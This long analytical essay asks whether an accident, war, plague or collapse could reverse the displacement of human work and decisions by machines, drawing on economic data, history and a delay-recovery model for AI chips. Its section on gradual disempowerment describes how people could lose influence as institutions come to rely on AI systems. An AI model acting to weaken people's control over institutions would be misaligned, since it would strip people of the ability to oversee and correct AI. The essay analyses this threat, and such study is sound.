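# Could a sudden incident or catastrophe reverse the displacement of humans by machines?

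## What the trend is and what would count as reversing it

Machines displace humans when they take over work and decisions from people, so that employers, governments and other institutions need people less. This began long before the computer. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, artificial intelligence (AI) has extended this displacement to programming, customer service and other office work.

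Some writers hold that only a sudden outside shock could now reverse the displacement of humans by machines. Whether they are right depends on whether an accident, revolt, plague, war or collapse would delay the trend, stop it, or give people back the work and decisions they had lost. Which of these outcomes to hope for is a separate question from how likely each one is, and people disagree about it. Those who fear for wages or for citizens' control of government might welcome a reversal, while those who expect AI to bring better medicine and an end to dull work would see it as a loss. Some of the events that might cause a reversal would also kill millions.

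### From single tasks to decisions

Displacement starts when a machine takes over one task. In a warehouse where a hundred people fetch, pack and ship goods, the owner might install a conveyor so that nobody has to carry boxes across the floor any more. The hundred people stay, and each now handles more orders. Most older technology worked this way, making people more productive or taking over something narrow such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic.

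A job disappears when machines do so many of its tasks that the owner no longer needs a person for the rest. For example, when robots fetch and pack goods, a warehouse owner stops hiring packers. The owner may never lay anyone off, because packers quit or retire and the owner does not replace them.

Displacement goes a step further when machines take over decisions as well as manual work. Software chooses what to stock, which supplier to use and how many people to call in on Monday, and a manager approves its choices, carefully at first and later out of habit. Manual work need not be automated first. Firms used algorithms to help make decisions in share trading, logistics and product recommendations while people still did most of the related manual work.

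The same ladder exists inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how an engineer's work changes with seniority. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer has to find out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. By Anthropic's account, its Claude models can now handle the first two kinds of problem, but large gaps remain in their judgement about which goals to pursue. The distinction between doing tasks and choosing goals matters when judging a shock, because an event could return tasks to people while leaving the decisions to machines.

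### How displacement could feed on itself

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of why the trend might become hard to resist. The term means the step-by-step loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing people. The ordinary incentives of firms, officials and consumers are enough to cause it, even if no machine rebels or deceives anyone.

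Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons institutions serve people. People vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, which gives institutions explicit reasons. The implicit reasons, which Kulveit and colleagues think matter more, come from institutions' need for people. A firm needs workers and paying customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue as a partial test. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, and their citizens have less influence over them.

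Competition then rewards whoever replaces people first. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night and retrain it quickly, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for software. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals, and may go out of business. States face similar pressure from other states. Expectations alone can speed up the displacement. If people believe machines will soon do a kind of work, fewer train for it and fewer firms pay for the training, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary.

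Each replacement also makes the next one harder to resist. A strike has little force when the employer can operate without the strikers. Consumers who have lost their wages have less to spend, so their preferences have less influence on what firms produce. A government that draws its revenue from the profits of AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and one with automated police and weapons has less reason to fear a revolt.

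Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not restrain the market, nor culture the state, because influence runs in both directions. Companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Fixing the problem in one of these areas can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the government for it, while the government depends less on them.

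The paper distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy and food because machines outbid them. The paper describes disempowerment as "effectively irreversible" once it has gone far enough, but its authors believe people can still intervene now.

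Much of this argument about incentives rests on a forecast that AI will match people across nearly all mental work. If AI stalls well short of that, people keep some of their bargaining power and the loop weakens. Critics object that the argument ignores how people resist. Kulveit and colleagues put no date on the process, but they propose tracking it through measures such as labour's share of income, the share of output that AI produces, and the fraction of large corporate decisions that AI makes.

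### Where displacement stands in late 2026

Labour's share of income is the part of the value of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. If machines do more of the production, it should fall, other things being equal. In US businesses outside farming, it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, puts it at 65 percent in the early 1950s.

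It is hard to say how much of that fall machines caused. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, so nearly all of the decline has happened since then. But most of it came before ChatGPT. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a version of the official series that sets the 2017 level at 100, stands at 93.7 for the latest quarter. That implies a share of about 56.5 percent in 2017, by which time about two-thirds of the fall since 2000 had happened. Earlier waves of automation may explain part of it, but the news site GDN Online also lists weaker trade unions and globalisation among the causes. Over the latest year, the share fell even though hours worked rose by 0.2 percent, because pay lagged behind the value of what workers and machines together produced.

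The series also leaves out government, non-profit bodies and households, so it covers only about 76 percent of the economy. The latest figure is preliminary and due to be revised on 8 December 2026. Kulveit and colleagues, who use a measure for the whole economy, describe labour's share of US output as stable at around 60 percent for more than a century, so whether there has been a long decline at all depends partly on the measure.

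Evidence on young workers bears more directly on AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, to follow employment from November 2022 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, much as the imaginary warehouse stopped hiring packers.

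The same study found no sign of displacement across the whole economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers showed no gap like the one among young workers.

The three economists describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain. The measure also misses robots almost entirely, because it ranks jobs by what language models can do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same payroll data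 monthly, puts stock clerks in the second least exposed group, so a warehouse could replace all of its clerks with machines and barely change the 19 percent figure.

The most dramatic numbers come from AI companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports by its own count that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that an earlier claim of 90 percent was probably untrue for the company as a whole. Anthropic calls its present figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines, but it also concedes that lines of code measure quantity and not quality. People still set the goals and review much of the result.

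AI companies are also a poor guide to how much code AI writes elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft's chief executive had said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30 percent of his company's code, and that a study in *Science* had found a share of 29 percent for Python functions written in the US and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both figures are old for this field, and the gap with AI companies may have narrowed.

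There is hardly any measure for decisions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the nearest thing, an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It grades the company's AI research on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it into use with no human involved. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and reached level 5 in none of it. These figures too are self-reported, drawn from the company's internal messages and documents, and they cover one unusual firm whose business is to automate its own work.

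The numbers show that displacement is well advanced in a few workplaces and visible among young office workers, but its effects on the economy as a whole are hard to separate from those of other causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

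### Delay, halt, reversal and redirection

Suppose that the warehouse now runs on robots and that one night all of them stop.

If the robots start again after a week, the event only delayed the trend. This is true even if the owner brought in temporary staff to pack boxes as people once did, provided the staff leave when the robots return. A ten-year stoppage would also be a delay if automation then picked up where it left off.

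If the robots never restart and the owner rehires no one, the warehouse ships less or closes. This is a halt, in which displacement stops growing for as long as the cause of the stop lasts, but people recover none of the work they lost. If the cause was a legal ban and a later government lifts it, the robots may return, which would make the halt a long delay.

Displacement could continue for years after an event that stopped AI development but left existing systems running. Anthropic expects that even if AI systems never improved beyond their mid-2026 level, firms would keep adopting them, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

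A reversal requires people to regain both the work and the decisions about it. For example, robots that pack goods would have to stop for good, and their owner would have to hire human packers again, who would keep the work, themselves or through their successors, for at least a generation. If the new packers take every instruction from scheduling software, the displacement is at most half reversed.

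Redirection means that automation continues in other tasks or under other rules. After a robot injures someone, a firm might fence its robots off and limit their speed, or give them up and spend the money on software to automate purchasing. In the second case, the packers may get their jobs back while the purchasing clerks lose theirs. This looks like a reversal to the packers, and only a count of jobs across the whole firm shows that it isn't.

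To judge whether the trend has reversed, we have to look at displacement across the economy, and across several countries for technologies that countries compete over. A single warehouse rehiring its staff is not enough, because its rivals may keep their robots and undercut it.

### Incidents and cataclysms

An incident is a sudden event that does limited damage, such as an accident, a security breach or an outage. Nearly all the workers, factories and know-how survive it, so the capacity to automate survives too. An incident can change the trend only through how people respond, for instance if lawmakers ban a machine, insurers refuse to cover it or customers avoid it.

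A cataclysm is a sudden event that kills very many people or destroys much of what an economy runs on. It can stop the machines without anyone deciding to, since robots can't run without electricity. But it also harms the people who would have to take the work back, and damages the roads, tools and training they would need.

Publicity does not affect whether an event counts as an incident or a cataclysm. If a robot kills a packer on live television, that is an incident, even if the whole world watches. A war that destroys the region's power stations and kills half the warehouse's former staff is a cataclysm, whether or not anyone connects it with automation.

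## The argument that only a shock could turn the trend

Kulveit and colleagues describe how displacement could feed on itself, but they stop short of saying that only a shock could turn the trend. Anyone who wants to draw that conclusion has to add a further step, the last of these four:

1. Firms and states that hold back from automation lose out to rivals that don't.
2. Voters, workers and customers can restrain automation, but only while firms and governments need them.
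3. Automation makes people less necessary, so their power to restrain it weakens as it spreads.
4. Nothing else in the economy or in politics is strong enough to restrain it instead.

If all of this is true, only something from outside can turn the trend.

A plague or a war clearly comes from "outside". But a population that came to dislike machines so much that it gave them up, to its own disadvantage, would also be acting against the incentives in the list. If this change of mind also counts as "outside", the conclusion is much weaker than "only a catastrophe can turn the trend". Samuel Butler and Jacques Ellul, the two best-known forerunners of the argument, both allowed for a change of mind.

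### Butler and Ellul

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, described machines as a new kingdom of life. He thought they evolved much faster than plants and animals because people select the best designs. In time, he wrote, people would be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would still need people to build, feed and repair them, and he thought it would be a very long time before machines could reproduce by themselves. His argument is an early form of the idea that people are safe as long as they are needed.

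Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. He took any objection that this was impossible as proof that people were already enslaved.

He returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an imaginary country of that name. Some centuries before the story begins, a professor there wrote a treatise arguing that machines would supplant humanity. He conceded that people who use machinery wherever it pays seem to do best, and warned that this is how machines gain power over them. Another writer answered that machines were merely extra limbs for the human body, but the professor won the argument. The Erewhonians destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country.

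In Butler's *Erewhon*, a book persuaded the Erewhonians to turn against machines, and the disaster came afterwards. The story therefore doesn't support the argument that only an accident, war or plague could turn the trend. *Erewhon* is also satire, and an invented country is no evidence about real ones.

Ellul, a French historian and sociologist, gave the argument its most sweeping form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods people have developed for doing things as efficiently as possible, in offices and schools as well as factories. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) explains that Ellul accepted that campaigners sometimes win, as American environmentalists did with clean air and water laws. He thought such victories happen within a larger tendency that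 no person or group controls.

Many readers took Ellul for a fatalist. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, disputes this, pointing out that Ellul called his forecast an extrapolation that "never represents more than a probability". In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul named three events that could prove him wrong: a general war might destroy so much that no technological society was left, growing numbers of people might recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to change course, or God might intervene.

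Only the war is plainly a disaster. In later essays, Ellul put his hope in what he called an ethics of nonpower, under which people would agree not to do everything they are capable of doing. Matlack notes that Ellul did not make clear how this ethic would take effect.

People may never change their minds on this scale unless a disaster frightens them into it. But that is a separate claim about what persuades people, and neither Butler nor Ellul argued for it.

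Ellul's version is also hard to use for judging events. A sociologist who reviewed the book objected that its thesis was largely true by definition, so nobody could falsify it. If every efficient method counts as technique, even a ban on robots would count as technique once officials enforced it with inspectors and databases. The narrower claim that machines are taking over people's work and decisions can at least be tested against evidence.

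### Whether competition punishes those who hold back

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. From the 1980s, many historians and sociologists of technology rejected this view. When they studied closely how the bicycle or the aeroplane was developed, they found people with rival ideas making choices, and many designs that were abandoned.

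Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, discussed the dispute in a 2015 article and again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. By then he was directing work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He thinks each side is right at a different scale. People in a single workshop or town choose what to build and use over a few years, but over centuries and across many societies, those who adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger force everyone else to copy them or lose resources to them.

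Dafoe rejects the idea that technology has a will of its own, but he gives competition a large role. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted more than two centuries, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the Japanese eventually lost the technology. Then, in 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government came to power and set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Some historians think this account overstates how far Japan gave up guns, since many remained in armouries and farmers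 used them to scare off animals. But few dispute that foreign pressure ended the country's isolation.

Defenders of the argument can cite Japan because competition eventually ended its restraint. But Japan held back for far longer than a generation, and no catastrophe forced it to start. It could hold back because it was an island that foreign powers mostly left alone, much as mountains isolated Butler's Erewhon.

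The pressure also varies over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders promote new technology because they fear that other countries will attack or coerce them, and they find that states adopt technology faster when international competition is stronger. This supports the first step of the argument, but it implies that the pressure eases when competition does. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although fear of falling behind a rival still motivates governments.

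Their evidence is about new technology in general, much of which makes workers more productive without replacing them. It can't be used to judge how hard competition pushes states to do without people.

### Whether people's power to resist must weaken

The claim that people can restrain automation only while someone needs them has been tested less. Pensioners look like a counterexample. Employers don't need them and governments spend a lot on them, but politicians court them because so many vote. A defender could reply that their votes count only because soldiers, officials and judges uphold elections, and governments still need those people. We would have to observe a democracy that had automated its army and administration to settle the point, and none exists.

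Resistance also need not weaken steadily. Displacement reduces people's leverage, but it also gives more of them a reason to use what they have left. If machines replace accountants and programmers well before they replace police officers and soldiers, large numbers of angry, educated voters could for years face a government that still depends on people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide displacement up to mid-2026, so most of any such period is still ahead.

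People can also fail to restrain a technology while they are still needed. Ellul served on Bordeaux's city council for less than a year and became convinced that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy. He thought that parties of the left and the right all accepted the supremacy of technique. Hanks and Hanks give the example of nuclear power in the United States, where insuring a power station against a major accident would have been prohibitively expensive in the 1950s, which restrained the industry. The government wanted nuclear power, so in 1957 Congress removed this restraint by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the owners would have to pay.

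Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, described another way restraint weakens. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), he argued that people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but mostly adapt to it once it is large, because companies, engineers, regulators and customers have all invested in it. Hanks and Hanks compare this to a ratchet, in which each move forward prepares the next.

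A technology can gain momentum without anyone losing bargaining power. American suburbs were built around the car, and their residents have plenty of votes and money, which they use to keep driving. If robots and AI systems become as deeply embedded, many of their defenders will be people who rely on them.

Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible, however. After the oil embargo of 1973, Americans began buying small imported cars, environmentalists pressed for new laws, and Congress set standards for fuel economy. Detroit's manufacturers then built smaller, cleaner cars. The embargo was an outside shock, but it worked through customers and voters, who still had influence over the manufacturers. It also redirected the momentum rather than reversing it, since Americans kept driving.

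Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate the effect of early choices on which technology wins. He thinks the winner was often the more practical option and would have won anyway. If he is right, sunk investments are a smaller obstacle to turning the trend than Hughes believed, but competition is a larger one, because people who abandoned a technology would have good reason to return to it.

### Restraint without a disaster

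The argument would fail if societies could give up a valuable technology just because they disliked it. Human reproductive cloning looks like such a case. In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within a few years dozens of countries had banned the cloning of human babies, though no cloned child had suffered or died. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Many people found the idea repugnant, and the high failure rate in animals gave them another reason to oppose it. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

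The usual reply is that nobody had much to gain by cloning babies, so countries gave up nothing by banning it. The history of cloning supports this, since restraint held for babies but largely gave way where there was more to gain. Companies clone prize cattle, polo ponies and pets, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration judged food from cloned cattle, pigs and goats safe to eat. Researchers also went on cloning human embryos to obtain stem cells.

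The history of biological weapons also fits the reply. The United States renounced them in 1969, partly because its leaders doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly expanded its programme.

Other cases count against the reply. New Jersey outlawed self-service petrol stations in 1949 and still had the ban in 2025. Stations there must pay attendants to do a job that customers and pumps do elsewhere, so the law has a cost, and it has kept people in work for more than seventy years. Competition hasn't undone the law because every station in the state must follow it, and few drivers will go far to save money on petrol. A law requiring human teachers or nurses might also survive competition, but a country that kept people in its export factories would be more exposed to it.

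Military rivals have also held back. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited their defences against long-range missiles. Each feared falling behind, but both judged that a race to build defences would be expensive and make neither safer. They could check compliance by satellite. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

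So restraint has been possible without a disaster when there was little to gain, when rivals could not undercut those who held back, or when rivals could verify that everyone was holding back. Because automation offers large gains, restraining it would require one of the last two conditions. These are easier to meet for a local service than for AI software, which a firm can copy and use anywhere in the world with little chance of detection.

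Each of these cases also involves a single technology. Displacement spreads through thousands of tasks, and a government that protected petrol attendants would have to decide separately about cashiers, drivers and clerks. Still, the cases show that the last step of the argument is too strong, because law and agreement have sometimes restrained useful technologies without a catastrophe.

### Why a shock might not be enough

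A shock might not turn the trend even if nothing else could. If competition drives displacement, survivors who still compete after the shock will have the same reasons to automate as before.

Shocks can even push towards more technology. Perry's arrival, a shock from outside, ended Japan's restraint. Dafoe cites another example from Hughes's work on British electricity. For decades Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its ideas about local democracy but were expensive to run. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War, when the country could no longer afford them and moved towards a national grid. But Parliament passed the law creating the grid in 1926, so the war can't have been the original cause, though the local systems still gave way to pressure over costs.

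Dafoe also cites the recovery of Germany and Japan after 1945. Both had suffered enormous destruction, but by his account they recovered within a decade and returned to their earlier path of growth. He takes this as a sign that deep forces counteract shocks to a society's course. But both countries had intact trading partners, so their recovery is weak evidence about a catastrophe that struck everyone.

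The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more general version of the idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He acknowledged that this could be false, for instance if some possible technology remained too difficult to develop however long people worked on it.

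Dafoe's account of AI research suggests why a delayed invention tends to arrive anyway. The basic ideas for training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once they were, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would soon have come up with the ideas if nobody already had. Destroying one laboratory, or even all the laboratories in one country, would therefore do little to stop others from making a discovery later.

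Bostrom's conjecture is about what people become able to do, but people don't always use the abilities they gain. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which brought human cloning closer, but the bans on cloning babies stayed in place. Displacement depends on whether people use the machines they can build, so a society that knew how to build robot nurses could still insist on human ones, just as New Jersey requires attendants to pump petrol.

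The proviso about efforts ceasing matters most for judging what a shock could do. Bostrom does not say that only a catastrophe could stop these efforts, so a lasting worldwide agreement could also stop them. But a pause is not enough, however violent its cause. If a war closed every AI laboratory for twenty years and the survivors then reopened them, the conjecture implies that they would still eventually develop the technology.

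## How to tell a delay from a reversal

In the first weeks after an event, a delay and a reversal can look the same. If a storm wrecks a warehouse's robots, the owner hires people to pack boxes, whether the robots will be back in a month or never. Five questions, taken in order, help to tell the two apart:

1. What does the event remove: machines, workers, knowledge, money or permission?
2. How long is the setback?
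3. Who still gains from automating afterwards?
4. Could people take the work back?
5. What would keep the change in place for a generation?

If somebody still has a reason to automate and can get the means, the event probably only delays displacement, by roughly as long as the event lasts. If nobody has both, displacement stops. A reversal also requires people who can do the work and something that keeps employers from going back to machines later.

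### What the event removes

If a storm wrecks the robots, the owner still knows what to order and may have insurance money to pay for it, so she mainly needs time to replace them. An epidemic that kills the packers makes robots more valuable to her.

Knowledge is harder to remove because engineers in many countries have it, though it can fade if nobody practises it for decades, as gunsmithing reportedly did in Tokugawa Japan. When investors withdraw their money, the factories and designs remain, and buying can resume once somebody expects a profit. A ban removes only the permission to use the machines, so firms can restart them the day the government repeals it, or move them to a country without a ban.

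Many events remove several of these at once, and the losses can have opposite effects on automation. A war might destroy robot factories, which slows automation, and also kill factory workers, which gives the survivors more reason to automate. It helps to list each loss separately, along with what survives, since people rebuild from what is left.

### How long the setback lasts

Suppose that the number of machines in use, or the stock, doubles every T months, and that an event destroys a fraction f of it. If the event destroys the same fraction of the factories that make the machines, output falls in proportion. The stock then grows from its lower level at the same percentage rate as before. To regain its old level, it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which takes

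T × log2(1/(1 − f)) months.

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. After a loss of 90 percent, the stock has to grow tenfold to recover, which takes about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of 10 months, that is about 33 months.

Recovery is much faster if the factories survive and their output keeps growing as it would have done anyway. After t months, they have added new machines equal to the old stock times 2^(t/T) − 1. Adding the surviving fraction, 1 − f, and setting the total equal to 1 gives 2^(t/T) = 1 + f. The time needed is therefore

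T × log2(1 + f) months.

Replacing the same 90 percent loss would take about 9 months. Replacing even the entire stock would take one doubling time, because an industry growing at this pace makes as many machines during each doubling as were in use at its start.

For AI, the machines that matter most are the specialised chips that train and run the models. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every 9 months. The table shows how many months it would take to regain the old level with a doubling time of 9 months and with a rounded one of 10.

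| Share lost | Chips and factories lost, T = 10 | Chips and factories lost, T = 9 | Only chips lost, T = 10 | Only chips lost, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 33 | 30 | 9 | 8 |
| 99 percent | 66 | 60 | 10 | 9 |

The 9-month figure is the doubling time of sales, while the formulas use the doubling time of the stock. The two become equal if growth stays steady for long enough, but they still differed slightly in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, which implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months. With that figure, recovering from a 90 percent loss of chips and factories would take 25 months instead of 30.

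The stock of chips can also regain its old level and still be below where it would have been without the event. If chips and factories are both down by 90 percent, and growth resumes at its old rate with a doubling time of 10 months, the industry stays 33 months behind indefinitely. If 90 percent of the chips are lost but the factories are intact, the industry nearly catches up. Thirty months after the event, the stock would be 7.1 times its old level instead of 8 times, which is less than two months behind.

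### Where the formulas can fail

Both formulas assume that growth continues at its old pace. That assumption fails if investors, customers or electricity suppliers drop out. If the doubling time becomes twice as long, so does the setback. The pace can also change without any shock. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the 2023 pace, the 30-month setback in the table would have been about 15 months. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

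Even if the chip factories survive, firms need data centres to run the new chips. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. If the event destroys the data centres too, firms could have replacement chips within eight months but nowhere to run them. The factories also need parts. If a single company makes an essential component and a fire destroys its only plant, chip output stops even though every other factory is intact. The length of the setback then depends on how long it takes to replace that plant, which the formulas can't estimate.

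Another assumption is that the number of machines is a good measure of the work they do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts annual growth at 2.6 times for computing capacity, but 4.6 times for capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If both rates continued after a 90 percent loss of chips and factories, computing capacity would recover in about 29 months and capacity to run agents in about 18. Displacement could also recover more slowly than the machines do, for instance if managers who had coped without AI systems for two years were slow to start using them again.

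The formulas also show that destruction by itself causes a limited delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the loss. With a doubling time of 10 months, each further tenfold loss adds only 33 months, so a setback of 25 years would require an event that left about a billionth of the machines and factories. Long before losses reached that level, there would be too few engineers, mines and power stations for growth to resume at anything like its old pace. A setback that lasts a generation would therefore have to come mainly from slow growth afterwards.

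### Computing through depression and war

The long record of computing costs offers a test of whether growth continues through severe shocks. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has claimed that the computing power a dollar buys grew exponentially throughout the twentieth century, uninterrupted by the Depression or the two world wars.

Detailed data from the economist William Nordhaus support only part of this. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to microprocessors. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand at 1 and compared each machine with it. He estimated a total improvement over manual calculation of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard used, but found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

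In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus estimated that computing power grew perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and by 55 percent a year between 1940 and 2001. It therefore went from doubling about every thirty years, at roughly 2.3 percent a year, to doubling every 19 months.

The First World War and the Depression therefore came when there was little growth to interrupt. Losing ten years of progress would have left machines only about a fifth less powerful, which would be hard to see in such rough data. The Second World War coincided with a sharp acceleration, so it doesn't show that shocks have no effect on the trend either. If anything, it suggests that a war can speed up a technology that armies want. Early electronic computers calculated the paths of shells and helped design atomic weapons.

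The size of the break is uncertain because Nordhaus changed his measure of performance at almost the same time as the trend changed. He used the speed of addition until about 1944 and broader tests after that. But an increase from 2 percent a year to 55 percent is probably too large for the change of measure to explain fully.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to displacement, which depends on how many machines people use. Nordhaus counts about 120,000 calculating machines made between 1901 and 1910 and about 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. Offices bought far more machines even though the machines improved slowly and the second decade included a world war.

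### Who still gains from automating

People tend to rebuild what they have lost if their reasons for building it remain. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) tested this for cities. In the Second World War, Allied bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. The bombing killed 300,000 people, and some cities lost half their population as people died or fled.

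The two economists followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombers had left about 80 percent of them virtually untouched. They compared how much each city grew or shrank between 1940 and 1947 with its growth afterwards. Population can change in wartime for many reasons, so the economists used the numbers of deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing.

Davis and Weinstein estimated a coefficient linking each city's wartime losses to its later growth. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the bombing had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes, and −1 would mean that each city had regained everything it lost. For growth up to 1960, they estimated −1.05, a full recovery within 15 years of the war. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, they estimated −0.76, meaning that bombed cities had regained about three-quarters of their losses by 1960. The adjusted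 estimate for growth up to 1965 was −1.03, a full recovery.

Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55 to 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and government reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth in each city.

The cities may have recovered because residents went home, since the bombing drove out far more people than it killed. In the 144 cities that had deaths, an average of only 1 percent of the population died. Davis and Weinstein answer this objection by pointing to Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed more than 20 percent of residents, and Nagasaki, where it killed about 8.5 percent. Returning refugees could not have made up for losses on that scale, and fear of radiation gave newcomers a reason to stay away. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most.

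The population of the port of Kure rose by half between 1925 and 1940 as Japan built up its fleet at the naval arsenal there. Allied aircraft bombed the city heavily, and after the war, when there was almost no demand for warships, it went back to its pre-war size. Davis and Weinstein left it out of their data for this reason. Kure is as useful as the cities they kept for telling a delay from a reversal, because it lost both its buildings and the reason to rebuild them.

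The Japanese evidence has limits. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the population, so their result can't show how quickly a whole country recovers. Most cities had escaped the bombing, and the railways still worked. Japan's cities also grew enormously in the decades after the war, so builders would have had good reason to rebuild almost anywhere. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes the findings on bombing's long-term effects as mixed.

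The test for a new event is whether the customers, rivals and generals who wanted the machines still want them. A warehouse owner who loses her robots in a fire will replace them if a competitor still has robots. If the event has ended the demand for next-day delivery, she may not replace them, but she won't need human packers either.

### Whether people could do the work

A person can take over a missing machine's work only if they have the skill and the tools, and are willing to do it at a wage the employer can pay. Learning the skill can take anywhere from a week to ten years. If the machine also made decisions, somebody has to know how to make them.

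The number of people needed may be the bigger obstacle. In 1909, Burroughs, which made adding machines, timed a clerk adding up columns by hand and with one of its machines. Nordhaus reports that the work took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. Burroughs was testing its own product, but if the result was about right, an office that lost its machines would have needed six times as many hours of clerks' time for its sums, which it might have managed by hiring.

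Computing has improved by a factor of a trillion or more, so however many people were hired, they could take back only a tiny part of the calculations computers do today. Everyone would have to do without the rest. It therefore matters which tasks people would take over and which would stop.

### What would keep the change in place

Suppose the warehouse owner has hired packers who are doing well. In most of the next 25 years, someone will offer to sell her robots. A law could prevent her from buying them, if it lasted and her competitors had to obey it too. Robots might also stay too expensive, perhaps because the event had destroyed something nobody could replace.

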